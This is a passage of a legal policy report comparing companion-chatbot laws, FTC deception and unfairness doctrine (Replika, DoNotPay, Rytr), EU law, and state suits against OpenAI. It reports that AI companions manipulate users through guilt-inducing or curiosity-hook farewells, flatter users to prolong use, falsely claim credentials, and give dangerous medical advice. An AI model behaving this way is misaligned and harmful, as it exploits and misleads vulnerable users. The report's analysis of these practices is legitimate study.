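The broad definitions fit people's behavior better than New York's, which could exclude general assistants. According to JCOTS, most people seeking emotional support from AI rely on those assistants. Broad definitions also require some ordinary business chatbots to carry notices, but notices are cheap. The breadth would be more objectionable if the laws also required companies to test every covered chatbot's advice.

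### Notices that the chatbot isn't human

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that "the user is not communicating with a human". Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* (2025) describes the notice as also stating that the AI can't feel human emotions, but the enacted section doesn't require that statement. Operators in New York therefore don't have to make the disputed claim about feelings that the North Carolina bills would require.

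Five of the twelve companion laws show how much the timing and enforcement vary:

| Law | In force | Notice to adults | Notice to minors | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | November 5, 2025 | At the start, at most once a day, and every three hours | Same as adults | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always, with reminders every three hours | Injured users, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
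| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | At the start and every three hours | At the start and every hour | Attorney general and injured users |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Only if a reasonable person would think it was human | Always, with reminders every three hours | Injured users, on the same terms as in California |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | January 1, 2027 | Every three hours | Every three hours | Attorney general, $1,000 per violation |

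Tobey and colleagues write that all twelve laws require operators to disclose that users are talking to AI. But for adults in California, the requirement applies only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human. An operator that calls its product an "AI friend" could argue that nobody is misled and therefore show no notice.

Suppose the woman talks to her companion for 45 minutes each evening. She gets one notice a night in New York and will get the same in Washington from January, but she may never see one in California. She won't reach the three-hour reminder in any of these states unless the law adds her conversations together. Colorado might do so, because the August draft of its Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would treat an interaction as continuous despite temporary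 pauses, even across separate chat threads.

Washington also regulates what the chatbot says after the notice. The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from "claiming to be human, including when asked", and from producing "any output that refutes or conflicts with" the notice. This should cover a companion that says it is in bed thinking of the user. It is less clear whether it covers "I love talking to you", because an operator could argue that claiming to have feelings isn't claiming to be human. Oregon forbids explicit claims to be sentient or human, but only when the operator knows or has reason to believe that the user is a minor.

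### Whether the notices work

Most people who download a companion app already know they will be talking to software. In the flattery experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues, neither seeing a banner much like New York's notice nor knowing that a reply came from AI reduced the flattery's influence much.

A notice might even encourage people to confide in a chatbot. In *It's only a computer*, Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had participants answer personal questions from a virtual interviewer on a screen, telling some that software controlled it and others that a person did. Those who believed it was software were less afraid to reveal things about themselves and showed sadness more openly, presumably because they did not expect a machine to judge them. People who open up to a machine may not believe its medical advice, but the more secrets a user shares with a companion chatbot,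 the more information it has that could be used to influence her.

A notice can make a large difference to people who would otherwise assume they were dealing with a human. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When a voice chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%. This is strong evidence that being a machine can be a material fact, at least on a sales call.

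The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) explains that legislators see notices as a way both to prevent deception and to curb excessive use. The evidence is much stronger for the first. Nobody in these experiments saw a reminder every evening for months, so repeated notices might still affect long-term users.

The notices cost little and are worth keeping because they inform some users. In Washington, they also give regulators a fixed statement to compare with the chatbot's later claims. But legislatures have little reason to expect a notice to make users rely less on bad advice. Operators may also cite the notice in their defense, as OpenAI successfully cited ChatGPT's warnings in the Walters case.

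### Claims to hold a license

Several companion chatbot laws forbid operators from programming or permitting a chatbot to claim to be a mental health professional, according to Tobey and colleagues. Colorado's law also covers other professions, including dietitians and lawyers. According to its official summary, an operator may not state that a chatbot's output is "provided by, endorsed by, or equivalent to" the services of certain licensed professionals.

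An April version of the Colorado bill would have prohibited "indicating or implying" this. Dropping that wording matters for characters like Emilie, because a description such as "Doctor of psychiatry" may only imply that a doctor's services are on offer, while "I'm licensed in Pennsylvania" is much closer to stating it. Even then, the restriction applies to what the *operator* states, so a court would have to decide whether the chatbot's words count as the operator's. Pennsylvania's medical board faces the same problem.

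California's companion law has no rule about licenses, but a separate statute, Assembly Bill 489, prohibits impersonating a licensed professional, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. JD Supra's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* notes that Oregon also has a separate law against AI posing as a human, particularly a nurse.

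Washington's companion law doesn't mention licenses either, but its rule against contradicting the notice that a chatbot isn't human could indirectly cover some false credentials. Emilie claimed to have trained in London and worked in Philadelphia. A regulator could argue that such claims contradict the notice, because only a person could have done those things.

### Flattery, dependence and the goodbye

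The most detailed rules about manipulation protect minors. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from answering a minor's goodbye with "simulated emotional distress, loneliness or abandonment", or from otherwise trying to arouse guilt or sympathy. Washington has a similar rule and also prohibits encouraging a minor to keep secrets from her parents or asking her to buy something to maintain the relationship.

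These rules closely match the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found. But Oregon's clause probably misses the more effective curiosity hook, which expresses no distress and asks for no sympathy. Washington's law would be easier to apply to that hook because it covers manipulative techniques that prolong an emotional relationship, and its list of examples isn't exhaustive.

Washington also prohibits "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" when the user is a minor. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) classifies this as a rule on sycophancy, but it doesn't cover a chatbot that agrees with a reckless plan without excessive praise. The word "designed" also limits the rule, because a model may learn to flatter from users' ratings without anyone at the company intending it.

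Connecticut went further for minors. Tobey and colleagues report that it bans companies from offering them a companion chatbot if the company can reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services in most circumstances. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill with a similar standard in 2025, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on such products for minors. This concern is fair because almost any general language model is capable of offering comfort that resembles therapy.

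None of these protections would help the woman, because she is an adult. De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on farewells also involved adults, so there is no good reason to think people stop being susceptible at eighteen. Lawmakers may be more willing to let adults choose a clingy companion, and some adults want one. But a user can want affection from a chatbot without wanting it to manipulate her whenever she tries to leave.

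### What a chatbot must say in a crisis

Crisis rules come closest to a duty to volunteer important facts. All twelve companion laws require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires the companion to make reasonable efforts to detect such expressions and to refer the user to a service such as the 988 crisis line, even if the user hasn't asked for help.

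The details differ by state. Oregon requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what the chatbot does if the user continues to express such thoughts after a referral. Washington also covers eating disorders and requires reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from describing how to commit self-harm. Colorado requires extra steps for repeated or severe warning signs, and its draft rules name clinical questionnaires operators could use to assess the risk.

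These rules show that legislatures are willing to regulate what a chatbot tells people about their health when the danger is serious and the right response is fairly clear. But a user who asks "Can I stop my medication?" expresses no wish to die, so a companion chatbot could reply "yes, if you feel ready" without violating any of the crisis rules.

### Penalties and lawsuits

Under New York's law, failing to give a required notice for 30 days could cost an operator up to $450,000. That money would go to suicide prevention, not to the users who didn't receive the notice, and those users can't sue under this law.

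California and Oregon let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees, but a user must identify a requirement or prohibition in the statute that the operator violated. If a companion chatbot in California shows every required notice and then gives a user dangerous advice about her antidepressant, the advice doesn't violate Senate Bill 243, so she can't claim the $1,000.

Violating Washington's chatbot law counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) explains that users can sue for their actual losses. But the act covers only injuries to business or property, so a user might recover her subscription fees but not damages for the pain of withdrawal.

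The $1,000 figure for Colorado comes from the advocacy group Healthier Colorado (2026), which adds that the law sets no cap on total liability.

The new laws in California and Oregon both leave an operator's other legal duties in force. A user who received bad medical advice could therefore still sue for negligence, and the operator could not defeat the claim merely by showing that it had displayed the required notice.

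### Colorado's "reasonable measures"

Many of these duties require only reasonable measures, and most states have not explained what those are, though Colorado is trying to. For minors, Colorado's law requires operators to take reasonable measures against "formulating, structuring, or optimizing a response that simulates emotional dependence", or one that simulates isolation from real-world support. For certain sexually explicit content, it instead requires "technically feasible measures".

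On August 11, 2026, the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, proposed rules on how his office would judge both. According to Tobey and colleagues, the office would consider which safeguards were available and how well they worked. It would also consider whether the company tested and monitored its chatbot, fixed the problems it found and kept records. A company could then comply even if its chatbot sometimes produced a forbidden reply, but not if it wrote a policy and never checked the results.

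The proposal would also require any notice or other communication that the law demands from operators to be "straightforward and accurate" and not misleading, taking users' vulnerabilities into account. This would stop a company from hiding its AI notice in confusing language, but it wouldn't extend to everything the chatbot tells a user about her medicine.

In *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado*, Wilson (2026) reported that parents who want a stronger law object that the "reasonable measures" standard leaves too much to the companies. The proposed factors partly address this objection, because the attorney general would judge a company's efforts by evidence. But a company would still design most of the tests itself.

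Colorado's revised draft rules, issued on October 6, kept the effective date of January 1, 2027. The cover letter promised only that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, said this promise would not bind the state later. The Chamber asked for at least a year to comply after the final rules are published. At the October 26 hearing, other business groups also objected to the timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*, while the privacy group EPIC and its allies asked for stronger rules.

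The rules were not yet final at the time of the hearing, and the Chamber expected the final version only shortly before January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* notes that the chatbot law doesn't require rules, so the law will take effect even if they are late. Tobey and colleagues think other states may look to Colorado's rules because no other state has issued comparable guidance. If so, a requirement to test for emotional dependence could later serve as a model for testing medical accuracy.

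### The four questions under the new laws

| Law | "Are you a licensed therapist?" | "Can I stop my medication?" | "You agree with me, don't you?" | "Why do you want me to stay?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah HB 452 | Must disclose that it is AI | Accuracy reviews, but only as part of an optional defense | No rule | Must disclose sponsors of products it advertises |
| Illinois therapy act | No AI therapy, whatever the chatbot claims | No AI treatment, whether the advice is right or wrong | No rule unless the reply is therapy | No rule |
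| New York | Notice that it isn't human | Crisis referral only | No rule | No rule |
| California SB 243 | AI notice if users would be misled; a separate law covers licenses | Crisis referral only | No rule | No rule |
| Washington HB 2225 | May not contradict the notice that it isn't human | Crisis referral only | Minors: no excessive praise designed to create attachment | Minors: no simulated distress at a goodbye |
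| Oregon SB 1546 | Minors: no material misrepresentation of its identity or capabilities | Minors: no overstating its capabilities | Minors: no affirmations meant to prolong use | Minors: no guilt or simulated distress at a goodbye |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | Operator may not state that its output equals a licensed professional's | Crisis referral only | No rule | Minors: no simulated emotional dependence |

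The companion laws are most thorough on whether the companion is human, which the woman never asks, and next most thorough on the question about the license. Both are easy to regulate because an investigator can check the chatbot's answer in a few minutes. A state would need experts and a testing program to enforce accurate answers about her medication, and it might also face a stronger free speech challenge.

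Gluck and Fryc's classification of chatbot bills shows how rarely legislatures have tried to regulate the accuracy of chatbots' answers. In March 2026, Gluck and Fryc were following 98 bills in 34 states. They sorted the ones that had passed at least one legislative chamber by more than a dozen kinds of provision, from age checks to advertising limits, and none of their categories covered accuracy.

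Some bills also lost their more demanding provisions before they passed. An earlier version of California's Senate Bill 243 required outside audits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Washington Legislature's *SHB 2225*, an earlier draft of that state's law, would have addressed the medication question directly. It would have required operators to tell users who sought medical advice that the chatbot was not a health care professional and "should not be used for mental or physical medical advice". The final law doesn't require this notice. The warning-label experiment suggests that the notice might not have changed many minds, but it would at least have warned users about the relevant risk when they asked for medical advice.

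The lack of accuracy rules is easier to defend for general conversation than for health advice. No legislature could sensibly require a companion chatbot to be right about everything. But Utah has already described a workable way to test mental health chatbots, and a state could require those tests for any chatbot that answers questions about medicines.

A smaller change would extend one clause of Oregon's law to adults. The clause requires reasonable measures to prevent a companion from making a "material misrepresentation" about its "identity, capabilities or training data", including when a user asks directly. If it applied to the woman, it would cover a chatbot's false claim to be a therapist and probably a false claim that it can judge whether she can stop her medication. It still wouldn't require the operator to tell her how the company profits when she stays, because a company's income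 isn't part of a chatbot's identity, capabilities or training data.

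## Replika and the federal rule against deceptive practices

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibited unfair or deceptive practices in nearly every line of business long before any state passed a chatbot law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it without finding a user who believed a false statement or lost anything by it. Replika is a good test of how much candor this rule requires. Luka, which makes the app, has advertised it as "the AI companion who cares", and in January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the FTC to investigate.

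### What counts as deception

The FTC (1983) explained its test in a letter to Congress. It has to show three things:

1. A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

The reasonableness requirement protects companies from far-fetched misreadings. For example, a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American bakery can still use the name. But if a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would react. The FTC gives the example of a cure marketed to the terminally ill. A company that advertises an app to lonely people would have to expect the same treatment. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and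 one is false, the company is liable for the false one.

The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material. If a companion chatbot falsely answers "yes" when a user asks whether it is a licensed therapist, and the answer counts as the company's statement, the FTC wouldn't need to prove that the answer was likely to affect users' decisions.

Omissions are harder to challenge. An omission is deceptive if people need the missing information to avoid being misled by a claim or a reasonable expectation, but the FTC has said that it isn't deceptive merely because the information would have helped consumers. So a companion app probably doesn't break the law by never mentioning how its company makes money. Replika's slogan "always on your side" is riskier, because it would be a half-truth if Luka tuned the app to prolong conversations against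 users' interests.

A disclaimer doesn't always protect a company. According to the 1983 letter, fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading headline, and a company that attracts a customer through deception may break the law even if she learns the truth before she pays.

### The evidence behind a health claim

When a company makes a factual claim in an advertisement, the FTC treats the company as also claiming to have a reasonable basis for it. Lawyers call this requirement substantiation, and the FTC has a separate policy statement on it. An untested claim can therefore be deceptive even if it later turns out to be true.

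The FTC usually expects companies to have scientific evidence, often from randomized trials, for claims that a product treats or prevents disease. POM Wonderful advertised its pomegranate juice as treating or preventing heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit agreed with the FTC that such claims needed at least one randomized trial, but rejected the agency's demand for two. The requirement for scientific evidence also applies to software. In 2016 the company behind Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle charges that it had advertised the games as protection against memory loss and dementia without good evidence.

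The best-known research on Replika would not meet this standard. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford published a survey in 2024 of 1,006 students who used the app, 3% of whom said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group and covered only people who had chosen to use Replika. The trial of Therabot had a comparison group, but its good results don't show that Replika works.

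The substantiation requirement, under which companies need evidence for what they advertise, is the closest federal consumer law comes to a duty of accuracy. It doesn't cover each answer a chatbot gives. Luka would need evidence to sell Replika as a treatment for depression, but if its advertising didn't mention depression, the requirement wouldn't make it test what the app tells a woman who asks about stopping her antidepressant.

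### Unfairness

The separate rule against unfair practices, which does not require a false statement, could apply to that untested answer. According to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh.

The most useful precedent is the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The agency accused Rite Aid of unfairness because its facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters and the company had not taken reasonable steps, such as testing the system's accuracy, to prevent this. Rite Aid settled and accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. Atleson, an FTC attorney, cited the case in *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a 2024 post on the agency's business blog where he warned companies not to offer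 companion and therapy bots without reducing the risk of harmful output.

An operator that gave its model a warmer personality and never rechecked its medical answers would have a similar problem. Withdrawal symptoms are a substantial injury, and testing accuracy is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. The operator's best argument is that users can avoid the injury by asking a pharmacist, whereas Rite Aid's customers didn't know the system had flagged them. But a user who receives a confidently worded answer may see no reason to check it.

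Manipulative farewells are a weaker case. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, the curiosity hook kept people in the chat for 82 extra seconds. If a companion app answered a million goodbyes a night with that hook, it would take up about 23,000 hours of users' time each night. The FTC accepts that a small harm to many people can be substantial, but under its 1980 policy on unfairness, emotional harm alone is ordinarily not enough. A company could also reply that anyone can close an app with one tap.

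### What the groups said about Replika

The Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed their complaint on January 28, 2025. They requested an investigation rather than filing a lawsuit, and the FTC is free to ignore the request. *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025) summarizes the accusations about advertising. *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* (Chow, 2025) adds details about what the app does once people are using it.

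| What the groups allege | Likely legal theory | What the FTC would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ads promise therapeutic and emotional benefits | Health claims without evidence | Whether Luka had any suitable trials |
| Ads promise results in language learning and financial coaching | Claims without evidence | Whether Luka had tested either |
| Ads misstate research and use testimonials from invented users, with real people's social media handles | False statements | What the studies found and who wrote the testimonials |
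| A companion sends a blurred "romantic" picture, and tapping it brings up an offer of the paid version | Deception or unfairness | How users understand the message, and how many pay |
| Companions mention the paid version at emotional or sexual moments | Deception or unfairness | Whether Luka chose the timing |
| Human-like design makes users emotionally dependent | Mainly unfairness | Whether the design causes substantial harm |

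The allegation about testimonials is the easiest to prove or disprove, and it has nothing to do with AI. The allegation about dependence is the most ambitious. The groups argue that the design itself deceives users into unhealthy attachments, but most of those users know they have downloaded an AI.

Replika didn't respond to Chow's requests for comment. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had told the Washington Post in 2024 that a company can't account for everything people say in a chat. This is a reasonable defense of an unexpected reply, but it doesn't cover advertisements, which a company approves in advance, or a purchase prompt timed to appear at a particular moment.

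### Is "I love you" a statement by the company?

Luka's advertisements are clearly its own statements. No court appears to have decided whether Section 5 treats a companion's messages the same way. In September 2025, the FTC ordered several chatbot companies to describe the claims they make to users, including "statements made or delivered through" their companions. An order to produce information doesn't settle the law, but it suggests that the agency sees a chatbot as a channel through which a company talks to its customers, much as the Canadian tribunal saw Air Canada's.

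The FTC has also brought cases against companies for using affection and curiosity to sell subscriptions. One, in 2014, was against JDI Dating, whose websites sent new members flirtatious messages from computer-generated profiles and required them to buy a subscription to reply. More recently, the anonymous messaging app NGL sent its users messages such as "one of your friends is hiding s[o]mething from u". According to the FTC, the company wrote many of these itself to sell subscriptions to people who wanted to know the sender. NGL and its founders agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to minors.

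In both cases users believed that a real person had written to them. A Replika user knows the companion is an AI, so the FTC would have to identify some other false belief that "I love you" is likely to produce. The obvious one is that the companion has feelings. Luka could call that belief unreasonable, like the belief about Danish pastry. But the FTC presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the company intended it, and Chow reports that Luka boasts in Replika's advertisements of users forgetting they are talking to an AI. Internal documents about what Luka wanted users to believe would therefore be important evidence.

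The FTC would then have to show that the belief is false. Atleson wrote that these products do not have feelings, but the FTC would find that hard to prove. The substantiation rule may avoid this problem. If "I love you" makes a factual claim about the product, the company needs a reasonable basis for it, and no company has evidence that its chatbot loves anyone. However, a court might well decide that a declaration of love is not a factual claim about the product.

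"I miss you" is easier to test. It suggests that the companion was aware of the user's absence, but an ordinary chatbot processes a conversation only when the user sends a message or the app is scheduled to send one. The company knows which of these triggered the message. If it scheduled the message for users who hadn't opened the app in three days, the message is a marketing reminder worded as an expression of feeling.

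The FTC could probably establish materiality, because affection is a central part of what Replika's customers were paying for. When Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika in February 2023, many users grieved as if a partner had changed overnight, and the company soon restored it for existing customers. The FTC's best case would be against a companion that declares its love and, in the same conversation, asks the user to upgrade. Atleson warned companies against using people's attachment to a bot to sell them more services, or having the bot plead with them when they try to cancel.

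### What the FTC has done about AI

The FTC's clearest success was against DoNotPay, which used a professional title to sell its chatbot, calling it "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its work. An order that became final in early 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it bars the company from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer.

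A company that advertised an "AI therapist" could face the same charge. The DoNotPay order is stricter than a ban on fake licenses in one respect, because admitting that a chatbot has no license wouldn't excuse an untested claim that it is as good as a licensed professional. But this approach is limited, because DoNotPay could still offer legal documents of any quality if it stopped comparing its service to a lawyer.

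Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) mentions a similar order against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said that tests on general text had put the accuracy at 53%. Sayyed (2026), in comments to the agency, cites both cases as ordinary applications of Section 5 to AI.

The FTC has retreated from a broader theory. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from a few words of input. The FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) announced a settlement that barred the company from selling the review generator. In December 2025 the FTC, under new leadership, set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

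The Rytr reversal makes it less likely that the current FTC will punish a company just because its product can produce false text. But Rytr's customers knew what they were getting, and any victims were strangers who might read the reviews. The reversal should reassure companion operators only modestly, because a companion gives false answers directly to the company's own customers.

### The companion inquiry

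In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots at seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Luka was not among them. The agency used its power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to answer. It defined a companion broadly enough to include general assistants, because any generative AI product that simulates human-like communication counts, for example by offering emotional support or professional advice. Among other things, the companies had to provide:

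- what they tell users about accuracy and reliability, including the reliability of characters presented as licensed professionals;
- how each product makes money, and any link they have found between revenue and the time users spend on it;
- features designed to lengthen conversations or make them more frequent, with monthly figures on how long users stay;
- the tests they ran before and after release, and the safety measures they considered but rejected;
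- concerns that employees had raised about harm to users.

These are nearly the documents someone would need to answer the question "Why do you want me to stay?" The user may never see them, because the FTC can publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. It does not appear to have released a report yet.

The FTC has announced no action on the Replika complaint, and other chatbot matters are unresolved. In January 2025 the agency referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, saying it had reason to believe the company was breaking the law or about to do so (EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025)). Truth in Advertising (2026), a watchdog group, asked the FTC in March to act on safety claims made by the chatbot app Shapes. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer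 Risks* (2026) relays reports from CBS and ABC that the agency is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies for possible violations of the FTC Act. Neither broadcaster said what conduct the agency is examining.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson may be reluctant to pursue the emotional claims in the Replika complaint. In 2024, when he was a commissioner, he opposed regulating targeted advertising on the basis of the feelings it causes, writing that regulators should avoid "creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". That objection would apply to a case about love-bombing but not to one about fake testimonials.

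Users can't sue under the FTC Act, because it gives them no private right of action. State consumer laws contain similar bans on deception, and eight states have sued OpenAI under theirs.

### A federal theory of accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC released its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains the reasoning. AI companies have spent years marketing their products as tools that give the best answer they can, so a company that steers a model away from a correct answer without telling users may be deceiving them.

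In its proposed policy statement on AI accuracy, the FTC is mainly concerned with ideological steering, including changes that companies make to comply with state laws. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) traces the proposal to an executive order on national AI policy. But the reasoning applies at least as well to sycophancy. Suppose a company advertises an assistant as reliable and then trains it on user ratings that reward agreement. When a user says "You agree with me, don't you?", the assistant praises a plan that it would have criticized if a stranger had described it. The company has steered the answer away from accuracy without the user's knowledge.

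The theory is weaker against Replika because Luka mostly promises care, not correct answers. A company could also comply by disclosing that its companion puts support ahead of accuracy, since the FTC accepts that truthful statements about a model's aims may prevent deception. The warning-label experiment suggests that such a notice would do little to protect users.

In Techdirt, Keith Fentonmiller objects that the FTC has not identified a single deceived consumer. This objection has some merit, because "helpful" is a vague promise and it isn't obvious that people take it to mean "as accurate as possible". The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that specifically advertised reliable health information. Fentonmiller also objects that the FTC's reasoning could expose a Catholic chatbot to charges of false advertising for giving Catholic answers, though this is mostly a free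 speech objection. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

### Italy's fine

The largest penalty against Replika so far came from Italy, under privacy law. On February 2, 2023, the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy because it was worried about children and emotionally fragile people. The app's stated policy excluded minors, but sign-up required only a name, an email address and a gender, and the app could send sexual replies to a child.

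The Garante suspended the block in June 2023 on condition that Luka made changes. In a decision announced in May 2025, it fined the company €5 million. It found that, at the time of the block, Luka had not identified a proper legal basis for using people's data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no way of checking users' ages. Luka had since added age checks, but the Garante considered them deficient. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, treats age verification as the most immediate compliance test for companion apps. The Garante also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trains the model behind Replika.

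None of these findings depends on whether a Replika told anyone the truth. A company could verify every user's age, write an excellent privacy policy, and still offer a companion that gives bad medical advice. The transparency rules do require candor about data, so a user who asks why the company wants her to stay should at least be able to learn from the privacy policy whether it trains on her conversations.

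### EU consumer law and the AI Act

The European Union's closest equivalent to Section 5 is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change a consumer's "transactional decision". The European Commission's 2021 guidance interprets that phrase to include deciding to keep using a service, for example by continuing to scroll through a feed. Deciding to stay in a chat after saying goodbye should count too, so European regulators may not need to show that a chatbot's manipulative reply to a goodbye led to a purchase.

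The directive is also better suited than American law to the question of why a companion wants a user to stay. Under the directive, a company misleads consumers if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice when the context doesn't make it clear and the failure is likely to affect their decisions. A companion's "please don't go" hides its commercial purpose. Users may not recognize that this plea is one of the ways Luka makes money, even if, as Luka could argue, everyone knows that an app with a subscription is a business.

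Two other provisions of the directive would help vulnerable users. The first requires regulators to judge a practice by its effect on an identifiable vulnerable group, such as people with a mental infirmity, if the company could reasonably foresee that the practice would distort that group's behavior in particular. The second prohibits undue influence, and one factor is whether a company knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment. If a companion chatbot mentions its paid version while a user describes a bereavement, that might count as undue influence.

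Italy's competition authority, which enforces the directive there, has applied it to chatbot errors. In June 2025 it opened a case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to better warnings, without requiring a more accurate chatbot. So regulators can treat a chatbot's unreliability as a material fact.

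Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2, 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Both bans require significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it, so a farewell that delays a user by a minute and a half would not qualify. A companion chatbot that deliberately persuaded a depressed user to abandon her treatment might violate Article 5, but an honest mistake about her medication would not, because the technique has to be manipulative, deceptive, or exploitative.

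Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. It requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. An app that calls itself an AI companion could rely on that exception, as it could under California's law. If a companion infers users' emotions from their voices, the company using that system must generally tell them. This duty doesn't cover typed messages, because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data. A chatbot may therefore infer from a user's words that she is sad without telling her it is doing so.

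## Eight states against OpenAI

State attorneys general can enforce their own states' bans on deception without waiting for the FTC. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable so that people would trust it, then told the public it was safe while it was reinforcing users' delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The lawsuits therefore center on flattery, which most of the newer chatbot laws don't address.

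### Why the states sued separately

All eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reported that Iowa's Brenna Bird said separate suits let each state use its own consumer law. Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted parents from his state on the jury. Kris Kobach of Kansas said it would be foolish to wait for Congress, where most of the 150 or so AI bills had not received a committee vote.

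The suits overlap but are not identical. Iowa relies on its Consumer Fraud Act and Kansas on its Consumer Protection Act, according to Carolino's *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* (2026). Nebraska adds a newer law on the design of online services for children. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes Nebraska's claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be "overly agreeable and feign human compassion". Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents, according to Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026).

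The legal theory is largely untested. When the Iowa Attorney General's Office sought to hire a private law firm on a contingent fee, it said that no court had yet issued a judgment on such claims.

### Florida's complaint

Florida sued first, on June 1, and its complaint sets out a similar theory at length. The complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, where, according to News From The States, the company promises that ChatGPT was "Built with safety in mind." Florida replies "Not so," which is the full text of the complaint's first numbered paragraph.

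The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida is asking for much more than truthful advertising. Quartz (2026) lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two of product liability, one of fraudulent misrepresentation and one of public nuisance.

To show what OpenAI promised, Florida cites Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and social media posts that promote ChatGPT for managing health care. It alleges that OpenAI never mentioned in the advertisements that ChatGPT can make things up. It contrasts these promises with a study in which two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words. The AI advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

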